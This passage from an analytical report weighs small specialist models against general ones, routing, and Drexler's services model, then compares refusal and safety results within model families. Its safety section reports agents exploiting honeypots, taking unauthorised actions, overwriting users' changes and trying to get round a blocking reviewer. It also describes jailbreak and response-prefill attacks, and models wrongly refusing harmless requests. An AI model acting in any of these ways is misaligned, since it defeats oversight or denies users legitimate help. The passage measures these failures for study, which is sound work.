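|---|---|
| $7.70 | 325,000 |
| $5.00 | 500,000 |
| $1.90 | 1.3 million |
| $0.50 | 5 million |

Halving the API price doubles the volume a specialist needs to break even. At Claude Haiku 5.5's list price, 1,000 calls cost a total of $0.50 if each uses 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At that price, the specialist might already need a second GPU to handle the break-even volume, and the added cost would raise that volume further.

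If the task changes every three months and each change requires new labels and training, the break-even volume at $5 rises from 500,000 to 1.1 million. If ten specialists share the GPU through adapters, it falls to 230,000 for each. At low volumes, even a large percentage saving is worth little. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) estimates that 10,000 medical cases a year would cost $72 with its small specialist and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a saving of $56.

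In *Exploring the Benefits of Just-in-time Model Replacement*, Strassenburg, Glavic and Rabl (2026) propose reducing the up-front cost through automation. Their system detects when a company keeps sending a large model the same simple task, finds and trains a cheaper model, and switches the requests to it.

### The argument for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that small models should handle most of the calls that agents make because they are capable enough for these calls, suit them better than large models do, and cost less. It defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters.

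Belcak and colleagues cite small models that match much larger ones, such as Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which beat GPT-4o at using software tools. They add that an agent uses only a narrow part of a large model's abilities, because the agent's prompts limit the model to a few tasks.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues that small models suit agents because the code around the model expects output in one exact format, which a small model can learn to produce consistently with a few GPU-hours of fine-tuning. An agent can also call a different model at each step, and every call it logs is a possible training example. The paper therefore proposes recording the calls, removing private data, grouping the recurring tasks, and training a small model for each on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Large models would still handle open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning.

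"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. It also estimates that small specialist models could handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. These percentages are judgments based on what the agents do, and the paper did not test them by replacing the models.

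Belcak and colleagues address the objection that a large model always understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that the research behind this claim does not account for fine-tuning, that a small model can be given longer to reason, and that agents break problems into steps too simple to need broad understanding. The last point depends on the problem being divided correctly, which may itself require a large model.

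The paper concedes more to the objection that large providers keep their machines busier and spread staff costs over more customers. It calls the economics "highly case-specific", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that small models are "necessarily" cheaper for the vast majority of uses. They are not cheaper in the break-even example, where the GPU sits idle. The paper also accepts that the industry's head start with large models might persist.

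Later commentators have raised other difficulties. In a letter NVIDIA published in July 2025, Alexei Novikov, who supports the paper's position, reported that practitioners increasingly see reasoning models as an alternative to workflows of many small steps. If they are right, there will be fewer narrow calls to hand over to small models. Wang objects that the paper does not explain how to get the right behaviour from a small model. Five untuned small models failed at the caregiver task, and the desired behaviour kept changing. One early version approved only 2 of 49 caregivers, and a one-line change to the prompt raised that to 40. Retraining a model for each change would have taken days or weeks, so Wang recommends settling the behaviour on a large model before distilling it.

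Cheap general models further weaken the case for specialists. Much of the saving from a specialist comes from using a smaller model, and a customer can get that saving with Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna without training anything.

Belcak and colleagues work at NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run these models. Several of their examples are NVIDIA products, including two families of small models and software for serving them. NVIDIA profits from the data centres that run large models, but it also gains if more businesses train and host their own models.

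### Specialists in production

Preply, a language-tutoring company, uses a specialist model to find grammar mistakes in lesson transcripts. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes the model, which has to name the grammar concept, mark the exact words and judge whether the learner used them correctly. Preply began with GPT-5.4, which was too expensive to offer to all learners, and replaced it with a Qwen3.5 model of 0.8 billion parameters. The table shows results on 689 human-labelled utterances. Precision is the share of the model's annotations that were right in all three respects, and recall is the share of the correct annotations that it found.

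| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with a long prompt | 67.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a long prompt | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Specialist trained on GPT-5.4's original labels | 56.6% | 44.5% |
| Specialist trained on corrected and added examples | 82.7% | 85.2% |

Most of the specialist's advantage came from its training data. GPT-5.4 reviewed its own earlier labels with hints from conventional grammar software, and wrote 90,000 extra examples that favoured rare concepts and mistakes. The specialist could outperform GPT-5.4 partly because GPT-5.4 had more help when producing the training data than when doing the task itself. Fine-tuning also let Preply cut the prompt from 3,810 tokens to 375. The specialist costs about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.4, not counting requests sent to GPT-5.4 when the specialist fails.

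Airbnb uses a specialist model with about 2 billion parameters to check user content against its rules on transparent pricing. Gibson and Elmalaha report in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* that it matches the quality of frontier models at about a hundredth of the cost and responds in under 100 milliseconds. Airbnb needs each response within 200 milliseconds because the check happens before the content appears. The company calls the model thousands of times a minute. Even 1,000 calls a minute would be 43 million a month, far above any break-even volume in the table.

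Small specialist models are also commonly used as safety classifiers. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open models that read a written policy and label text according to it, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. In one test, a model had to apply several policies at once and get every label right. The smaller version scored 43.6%, about the same as gpt-5-thinking (43.2%) and well above gpt-oss-20b (32.1%), the general model OpenAI trained it from. On ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot, it did slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking.

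OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models. The models are also too slow to examine everything on a large platform. OpenAI runs its internal version as part of a cascade, in which smaller classifiers choose the content that needs a closer look.

Small specialist models also write code. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) describes a workflow automation system with millions of users that turns plain-language requests into code. Fine-tuned small models produced code comparable in quality to that of a GPT-4 system, faster and for less money, though GPT-4 was an old baseline by then. Adapters tailor the model to individual customers.

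Wang's caregiver model was not yet in live use, but its test shows why a company should look at the kinds of mistakes a specialist makes. A professional scheduler reviewed the 77 cases where the student disagreed with the teacher's recorded decision, and sided with the student in 48. The student was more accurate overall because it wrongly rejected fewer suitable caregivers, but it approved 27.3% of those the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the teacher. An agency that worries most about sending an unsuitable caregiver might prefer the teacher.

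### General models that replace specialists

General models also replace specialist ones. Strassenburg and colleagues note that companies once had to develop their own models to sort reviews or support tickets, but increasingly use general models instead. A general model may cost more per call, but the company doesn't need labelled data or anyone to maintain the model.

AI developers also combine specialists into general models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), training one model on mathematics, then code, then agent tasks tends to damage the skills it learned earlier. DeepSeek therefore trained a separate expert for each domain and used on-policy distillation to combine them into DeepSeek-V4. NVIDIA did the same with more than ten specialised teachers for its flagship, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teachers are usually as large as the student, so the resulting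 model is no cheaper to run than any one of them. However, customers get all the teachers' skills in one model and don't need a router.

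## Whether multi-model systems show that AI is becoming a set of specialised services

DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction from a well-known forecast when it combined separate experts into one model. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could develop as a growing collection of services instead of one general agent. A product that divides its requests among several models looks like an early version of such a collection. How closely it matches depends on what Drexler predicted and how the models in the pool differ.

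### Drexler's services model

Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as services, where a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Much of the earlier writing had imagined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that would improve itself until it could do almost anything, and would pursue its own goals in the world. In one of Drexler's examples, a translation system receives a text, returns a translation and is then finished. Knowing a great deal of history, psychology and engineering would help it translate better, but in Drexler's view this knowledge need not lead it to plan anything beyond the translation.

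In Drexler's model, general intelligence is the ability to develop new services as people ask for them. That work can be divided among services that interpret a request, propose a design, build it, test it and upgrade it. Drexler argues that once the services cover practically every task, together they can do whatever an AGI agent could, although none of them has to be such an agent. He calls this comprehensive AI services.

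If the model is right, deployed systems should contain broad services that use and coordinate narrower ones, so that their structure is "neither atomized nor monolithic". They should also have some way of matching tasks to services. Drexler suggested representing both as embeddings and picking the service closest to the task, much as a nearest-neighbour router does. He also expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover all human knowledge. He wrote that it would be surprising if a single network architecture turned out to be the best at proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French.

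The model doesn't predict that agents will disappear, because an agent with a limited task can be a service too. It also doesn't require each component to have narrow knowledge, as the translation example shows. Its main argument is that AI tools will speed up the research that produces better AI tools, without any one system having to rewrite itself, and a router that sorts support messages is not evidence for or against this claim.

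### Compound AI systems

Zaharia and colleagues made a related argument about present-day engineering in a 2024 post from Berkeley's AI research group. According to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), the post introduced the term "compound AI system" and said that the best results increasingly come from systems with several parts instead of from a language model alone. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) gives the post's definition as a system that tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components. Writers abbreviate both this term and Drexler's to CAIS, but Drexler's report is about what very advanced AI might look like.

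A chatbot that looks up a customer's bill before answering is a compound system even if it uses only one model. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents these systems as graphs, in which each node is a module and each arrow carries one module's output to the next. One of its examples is self-refine, in which the same model can draft an answer, criticise the draft and revise it. A system can therefore divide its work into specialised steps without containing any specialised model, so the growth of compound systems is only weak evidence that models themselves are becoming specialised.

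### A test for tiers and specialties

One way to tell whether the models in a pool are specialised is to rank them separately on each type of task. If the order is always the same, the pool is a ladder of cost tiers. If the order changes from task to task, the models have different strengths. These are invented accuracies for a ladder:

| Model | Billing questions | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
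| Small | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Medium | 88% | 60% | 80% |
| Large | 92% | 85% | 90% |

The next pool has the same nine numbers in a different arrangement:

| Model | Billing questions | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| C | 88% | 40% | 90% |

The difference matters for a router that knows only the type of task. Its possible gain in accuracy is:

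gain from specialisation = average of the best score on each task − best average score of any one model

In both pools, the best scores on the three tasks are 92%, 85% and 90%, which average 89%. The large model in the first pool averages 89% by itself, so a router can only save money. In the second pool, the best single model is B, which averages 81.7%, so choosing a model by task adds 7.3 points.

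A positive gain does not mean that the pool contains specialist models, which are not expected to do well outside their own field. Model B scores at least 80% on everything, so it is a general model with a relative strength in coding. Model C, with 40% on coding, is closer to a specialist. Small reversals in the models' ranking may also be due to chance, especially on short tests.

### How models rank on real tasks

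The scores that Li and colleagues published for LLMRouterBench can be used for this test. Here are four of their 13 flagship models on software issues (SWE-Bench), short factual questions (SimpleQA) and conversations that require using tools (τ²-Bench), with list prices per million input and output tokens:

| Model | Prices | SWE-Bench | SimpleQA | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $1.25, $10 | 15.8% | 47.9% | 70.1% |
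| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25, $10 | 34.6% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $3, $15 | 34.6% | 15.1% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30, $2.50 | 18.2% | 29.8% | 32.4% |

The first three models come from different companies, and their order changes in every column. Price doesn't explain this, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same list prices. The two Gemini models, however, look like tiers. Pro beat Flash on every dataset but one of the ten. The exception was a mathematics set, which is odd because Pro led by 22 points on the other mathematics set. GPT-5 likewise beat GPT-5-Chat on all nine datasets that both were tested on.

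A company's models don't always rank in the same order on every dataset. Qwen has two models with 235 billion parameters, one of which reasons before it answers, and each did better than the other on some of the ten datasets, with a split of six to four. But they differ in how they were trained to think, not in size or subject, so this is closer to a difference in effort settings than to a division between, say, medicine and law.

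The differences between companies were worth fairly little in accuracy. The gain from specialisation over GPT-5 was 3.2 points, or 1.5 without SWE-Bench.

In their other test, Li and colleagues used 20 models of similar size because larger models usually beat smaller ones. This removed most of the differences in overall ability, which should make differences in particular strengths easier to see. Shihab and colleagues cite averages of 68.0% for the best fixed model and 73.1% for the best model on each dataset, a gain of 5.1 points. The oracle reached 91.6%, but the remaining gap is a poor measure of specialisation because the oracle also benefits from lucky guesses and repeated chances. Chen points out that knowing exactly how often each model is right is not enough to work out an oracle's score. If two models are each right half the time, the oracle could score anywhere from 50%, if they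 are right on the same questions, to 100%, if each is right whenever the other is wrong.

Three of the 20 small models were trained for a particular field. This table compares them with Qwen3-8B, a general model, on short programming exercises (MBPP), harder programming problems (LiveCodeBench), questions about financial reports (FinQA) and medical exam questions (MedQA):

| Model | Field | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | FinQA | MedQA |
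|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | code | 76.0% | 27.9% | 63.2% | 48.8% |
| Fin-R1 | finance | 69.0% | 6.8% | 68.7% | 63.2% |
| UltraMedical | medicine | 53.9% | 13.4% | 54.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | general | 54.7% | 67.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |

Each of the first three models beats the other two in its own field, as one would expect in a market of specialists. But the general model, Qwen3-8B, beats the finance model at finance and the medical model at medicine by wide margins, and it beats the coding model on the harder programming problems. UltraMedical's medical training seems to have added very little on this test, since Llama 3.1 8B, the general model it was built from, scored 68.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialists, because Qwen3-8B is newer than some of them and can reason before answering. A medical model made from Qwen3-8B might well beat it. Specialists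 can still win on a narrow task with good training data, as Preply's grammar model did when it outscored far larger general models.

The division of labour in Lee's fixed table is less clear than its use of seven models suggests. The table has 21 entries, one for each combination of seven task types and three languages. The chosen model had the highest score outright in only five entries. In ten it tied for first place and was chosen on price, and in six it was one question behind the leader. Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, all cheap general models, filled 16 of the 21 entries. Each entry was based on only 14 questions, so ties are unsurprising, and a longer test might have separated more of the models.

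Korean coding, the most expensive entry in the table, went to Claude Fable 5 for its accuracy, an advantage that appeared in both of Lee's runs. This entry accounted for 88% of the table's total cost. Sending all coding to Grok 4.3 would have cut the bill from $3.33 to $0.51 and lost three correct answers out of 294. Still, choosing a model for each type of task gained 21 correct answers, or about 7 points, whereas it would have gained none if Lee's pool had been a pure ladder.

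### What commercial routers choose

Companies mostly talk about cost when they describe their use of routing. *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, an article by 潘 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes businesses that send routine work such as summarising email to cheaper models. Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, says its routing product is popular because customers are using up their AI budgets too quickly.

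OpenRouter's automatic router lets customers set their preference between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. 潘 reports that it picks Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheap general model, about a third of the time, and the much stronger GPT-5.5 only about 10% of the time. One would expect these shares if the router chose between general models by strength and most requests were easy. But they don't rule out specialisation, because they aren't broken down by task and they depend on where customers set the scale. The totals could be the same if Flash Lite received most of the translation and GPT-5.5 most of the mathematics.

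A system from the Japanese company Sakana AI is better evidence that models have different strengths. In tests, it sent mathematics mainly to GPT-5.5 and science to Google's Gemini, because it rated each as the better model in that field. The company says the whole system performs about as well as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos Preview on coding, engineering, science and reasoning. So the best model appears to depend on the subject. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini can each handle both subjects, so the system is dividing work between two generalists.

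*State of LLM Routers in 2026* (2026) gives a literal version of that example in Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. Harvey says it uses several models because different models are better at different kinds of legal work. It can tell from its software whether a lawyer is drafting a contract or preparing for a trial, so it can choose a model by the type of work without guessing from the request.

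Palantir, which sells data software to companies and governments, reports a 97% saving on computing costs in one case after its routing tool moved a task from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Nano, a newer and smaller model in OpenAI's range. Palantir chose the case itself and gives no measure of quality before and after the switch. A construction company, McCarthy Building, also reported using 60% fewer tokens than a year earlier with the same tool. Switching to a cheaper model lowers the price of each token but would not obviously reduce the number used. The more likely explanations are that the tool also rewrites prompts and blocks duplicate requests.

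Buyers of general models often have to find out for themselves what each model is for, whereas sellers of specialised services would probably advertise it. Shriyash Upadhyay, a founder of the routing company Martian, told reporters that the differences between models keep changing and that no company has enough data on every kind of task. Martian therefore studies the computations inside models, as well as their answers, to learn what they are good at. These strengths seem to be largely accidental results of how each company trains its models, and a new release can remove them.

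### Bounded tasks and general models

The argument that multi-model systems support Drexler's view starts with economics. Companies save money by dividing work into limited tasks and giving each task only as much computation as it needs. How the work is divided can matter more than which models do it. *State of LLM Routers in 2026* describes the Minions experiment, which paired a small model on a user's device with a frontier model to work on long documents. When the two models just exchanged messages, they kept about 87% of the frontier model's quality. When the frontier model instead broke the job into focused subtasks for the small one, they kept nearly 98%, at a fraction of the cost of using the frontier model alone.

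Drexler's report separates what a service does from how engineers build it. By that distinction, a general model that receives only invoices and returns only totals is providing a bounded service, even if it could also answer questions about cooking. The components of a multi-model system can therefore provide specialised services even if they are all general models at different prices and the small one is cheap because of its size.

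This answer is consistent, but it makes routing weaker evidence for his services model. If a general model counts as a translation service when it translates and as a coding service when it writes code, then the services model fits a company that uses one model for everything as well as it fits a company that uses ten. Routing would be evidence for the more specific prediction that attempts to build one system for everything would run into diminishing returns, but that prediction has done badly, because the same model now translates, writes software, answers medical questions and does mathematics.

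Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas language models had shown that one general technology could provide many. He also accepted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that packing broad abilities into a single system would be too complex. He still thought his abstract model fitted the facts well, because developers use training and prompts to adapt general models to particular roles, and the models' generality makes this easier.

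That seems right about how companies such as Preply and Airbnb use models, but it is a more modest claim than the one from 2019. Routing best supports the conclusion that companies divide work into bounded tasks and buy the cheapest general-purpose model that can do each one adequately. Specialised models are useful mainly where volume is high or answers must be very fast.

### General models that absorb special tasks

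The balance between general and specialised models can also change over time, and in two cases the specialised parts were temporary. Drexler predicted in 2023 that leading general-purpose systems would very likely use several models even for language tasks. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 two years later, but effort settings on one model later replaced most of the switching. DeepSeek trained separate experts only as a step towards a single model.

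Someone who favours the services model could reply that general models absorb tasks at the top of the market while small models take them over at the bottom. Once a frontier model can do a task reliably, a company can use its answers to train a cheaper model, as Preply did with GPT-5.4. New specialists would then keep appearing as old ones became unnecessary. But cheap general models are also improving, and their price cuts reduce the savings from using a specialist. Whether the number of specialists grows therefore depends on whether new high-volume tasks appear faster than general models become good and cheap enough to handle them. Routing benchmarks can't show which is happening faster, because they test a fixed set of models at one moment.

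A general model can even do the routing. Hunter Bown, who works on agents at Arcee AI, gives DeepSeek V4 Flash a list of models and asks it to choose one for each prompt. It performs the same service as the specialised matching system that Drexler described, though it is a very different kind of system.

### General agents that use services

The services model was partly an argument about which systems people would want to build. Drexler reasoned that companies and armies value what AI can do for them, and that they could get all of it from services without the difficulty and danger of a self-modifying agent. One critic objected that an owner might want an agent that can be told to earn money and then left with hardly any supervision. A collection of services would give the economy as a whole the same abilities, but the owner would still have to run the business. Drexler could answer that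 running a business is also a service, which other services could combine to provide, but together those services would then form the kind of agent the critic described.

Drexler's report allows for this. It states that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that someone will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. Services could even make the agents easier to build. In 2023 Drexler added that language models had made general agents look more directly achievable than he had thought.

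Systems that route between models already combine bounded services with general agents. In Devin Fusion, a frontier model pursuing a longer task delegates bounded work to a cheaper "sidekick" model. This makes the agent cheaper to run, so cost savings from routing are not evidence against a future with general agents and might bring it closer.

How bounded a multi-model system is depends more on its instructions and permissions than on how many models it contains. Suppose one customer asks an agent to fix a billing error, and another asks a second agent to run an online shop indefinitely and make as much money as possible. Only the first job has a natural end. Yet both agents might send the router similar requests, such as to write an email to a customer or check a payment. A router that sees one request at a time could choose the same small model for both.

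## How refusals and safety differ within one model family

A router's choice between a small model and a large one may determine whether the user gets an answer or a refusal. The usual router objective doesn't include refusals. They are hard to add because one model name can cover several versions, effort settings and routes of access, and each may refuse different requests.

### Random variation

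A model can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the word choice is). Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18.4% to 27.7% of prompts had answers with more than one label. That count includes changes from refusal to partial help as well as full reversals, and it would have been lower with fewer answers per prompt.

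Reducing randomness by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of prompts whose label changed across five answers from 19.6% to 9.5%. The least stable prompts mostly asked for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Stability also differs from safety, since the most stable of the four models, Gemma 3 12B, had the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%.

If a model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, two runs of that model disagree with this probability:

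chance of disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, a test that asks two identical copies once each will find a difference between them 18% of the time. A user who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one answer. Larsen found that a single response matched the majority verdict of all 20 responses for 92.4% of prompts, and the majority of three matched it for 95.0%, and recommends using at least three. These errors partly cancel when averaged over hundreds of prompts, but some safety tests are much smaller.

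### GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports safety tests for three sizes of one family: Sol, which was then the flagship; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the cheapest. The content tests use difficult conversations based on cases that earlier models handled badly, and they exclude the classifiers that surround the models in a product. The score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies. In the last two rows, an agent had to complete a task without overwriting the user's changes.

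| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Extremism | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Hate | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| Gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Sexual content | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.944 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Avoiding overwrites | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
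| Avoiding overwrites and finishing the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Terra scored higher than Sol in seven of the eight content categories, and Luna scored higher than Sol in six, mostly by tiny margins. Gore is the exception, with Sol ahead of both. All the published gore scores match whole numbers out of 65, so the test may have had only 65 prompts. Sol would then have handled 46 of them properly, Terra 39 and Luna 38, and Sol's lead of seven or eight prompts could be partly luck. The gore policy also covers only gratuitously graphic descriptions, while help with actual violence belongs in the first row.

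The overwriting test shows a more convincing decline with size. To leave the user's changes alone, an agent has to notice them and keep track of them while working on something else, which takes ability as well as safety training. The gap disappears when the safe behaviour is simpler. In a test of whether the models ask for confirmation before a financial transaction, Luna scored 1.00 and the other two scored 0.98.

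A month later, the order on gore reversed. OpenAI tested new ChatGPT versions of Sol and Luna at their lowest effort setting, and Luna scored 0.865 on gore against 0.765 for Sol. Luna also led on sexual content, by 0.974 to 0.914. The model versions and probably the effort settings differed from those in July, so it is unclear what caused the reversal. A company that routed gore-related requests to the model that scored higher in July would have been sending them to the lower-scoring one in August.

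Differences in ability were steadier. On the kind of health questions clinicians ask, the August version of Sol scored 54.0 and Luna 44.1. The August results also suggest that tests may not predict how a model behaves in live use. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies was 0.901 for Sol, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried Sol on live users.

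### GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna

The next generation had a new flagship, Astra, above Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tested all three against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. This table gives the share of attacks that each model resisted, again without the surrounding classifiers:

| Subject of the attack | Astra | Sol | Luna |
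|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

On these tests, the larger models were mostly safer. Luna's lead over Sol on cybersecurity is probably real, since the 95% confidence intervals (83.8 to 90.5% for Luna, 75.4 to 83.5% for Sol) do not overlap. However, OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Luna wrongly refused 4.2% of harmless biology questions, compared with 3.6% for Sol and 2.2% for Astra.

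Model generation mattered more than model size. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, far fewer than GPT-6 Luna. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because other models had generated the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Luna also wrongly refused slightly more of the harmless biology questions than GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, which each refused 1.1%. With the protections for users under 18 switched on, GPT-6 Luna scored higher than GPT-5.6 Luna in five of six categories. It scored lower on self-harm, but that difference could be due to chance.

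Luna sometimes did better than Sol when the models worked as agents. In one test, difficult hacking exercises contained a honeypot, a planted opportunity to break the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. None of the GPT-6 models tried. Another test let agents discover a message board where other agents seemed to be posting. In the runs where GPT-6 Sol found the board, it took a specified unauthorised action 11% of the time, while Astra and Luna never did.

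Lower ability may explain part of Luna's good conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 89% of its attempts on the honeypot and Luna in only half, so Luna may also have overlooked some of the openings that Sol noticed. GPT-6 Luna found the message board in 76% of runs, against at least 96% for the other models. Luna also did not behave better in every situation. When an automatic reviewer blocked a command, GPT-6 Luna sometimes tried, without success, to get around the block, while Astra and GPT-6 Sol never tried.

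### Families from other companies

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from many developers on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests come in sets of three that ask for the same kind of work on different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict legal control. Each model received the same short instructions and answered every request five times, and a panel of other models judged the answers. A further 15 requests were so plainly harmful that any well-trained model should refuse them.

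On the main 141 requests, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. These are the rates for ten of the models:

| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Controlled toxin or organism | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
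| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Google's two models fit the common expectation that a smaller model is less safe. Flash Lite refused fewer than half of the plainly harmful requests, and it complied fully with 93.2% of those about controlled toxins and organisms. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rarely refused the toxin and organism requests outright, but it complied fully with only 16.2% and gave partial help with 64.3%.

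Anthropic's models do not fit the expectation. Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6 were within about one percentage point of each other in every column. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 was far larger than the difference between tiers. Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them about ordinary human proteins, and did not start answering any that Opus 4.6 had usually refused.

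GPT-5.4 Mini's measured refusal rate on plainly harmful requests was 10.7%, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, but the two models belong to different generations and the test was crude. A program searched the first 600 characters of each answer for refusal phrases, so it could miss a hedged refusal. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 Mini appears to refuse more of the ambiguous requests than of the plainly harmful ones.

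A high refusal rate is also poor evidence of good judgement. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells risky requests from harmless ones by subtracting:

discrimination = share refused for controlled toxins and organisms − share refused for human proteins

Kimi K2.6 scores only 3.8 points (95.3 − 91.5) because it refuses nearly everything. Grok 4.20 scores 78.7, the highest of the 19. But the requests about controlled toxins and organisms describe legitimate research, so refusing them is not always right. If the formula uses the plainly harmful requests instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 13.2 points to 92.2. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which requests one thinks a model should refuse.

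### The route to the model

Some of these refusals may come from content filters rather than the models. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as through the others, after allowing for task type and risk level. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 5.7 to 78 when each model counts as one observation. The recorded reason for 2,218 of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals was a safety policy, and all its refusals of the plainly harmful requests came back as blocked by a content filter. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat the result as a property of the whole route, including any filters, rather than of the models' weights. A shared filter would also explain why Sonnet and Opus were so alike.

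BioSecBench-Refusal (Wintermute et al., 2026) found something similar with agents. It tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused 7 to 74% of the routine tasks and 1 to 62% of the hazardous ones. Filters in the providers' APIs caused most of the refusals, before the agent had begun to reason about the task. These filters have to detect a concealed hazard from a task's surface features, which may be why many combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones.

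Refusals can also depend on the customer's account. OpenAI gives vetted biology organisations some help that it withholds from other users, and it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more broadly for users it has flagged as high risk. With its safeguards in place, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that the testing organisation SecureBio thought it should refuse, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and answered 99%.

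Even the choice of interface can change how often a model responds unsafely. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) at Huawei, a different group from the one behind LLMRouterBench, sent plainly worded harmful requests to DeepSeek V3.2. The model gave unsafe responses to 1.7% of them through a chat interface and 40.6% through an interface for filling in missing text, presumably because its safety training mostly used conversations.

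Some chat interfaces also let the customer write the beginning of the model's response, so an attacker can make it look as if the model has already agreed. This raised the share of unsafe responses from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it made no difference to GPT-5.2. To learn how the models in its pool refuse, a company therefore has to test them through its own accounts and gateway, with its own instructions in place. OpenAI's tables don't measure this, because they leave out the classifiers.

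### Size and effort in open models

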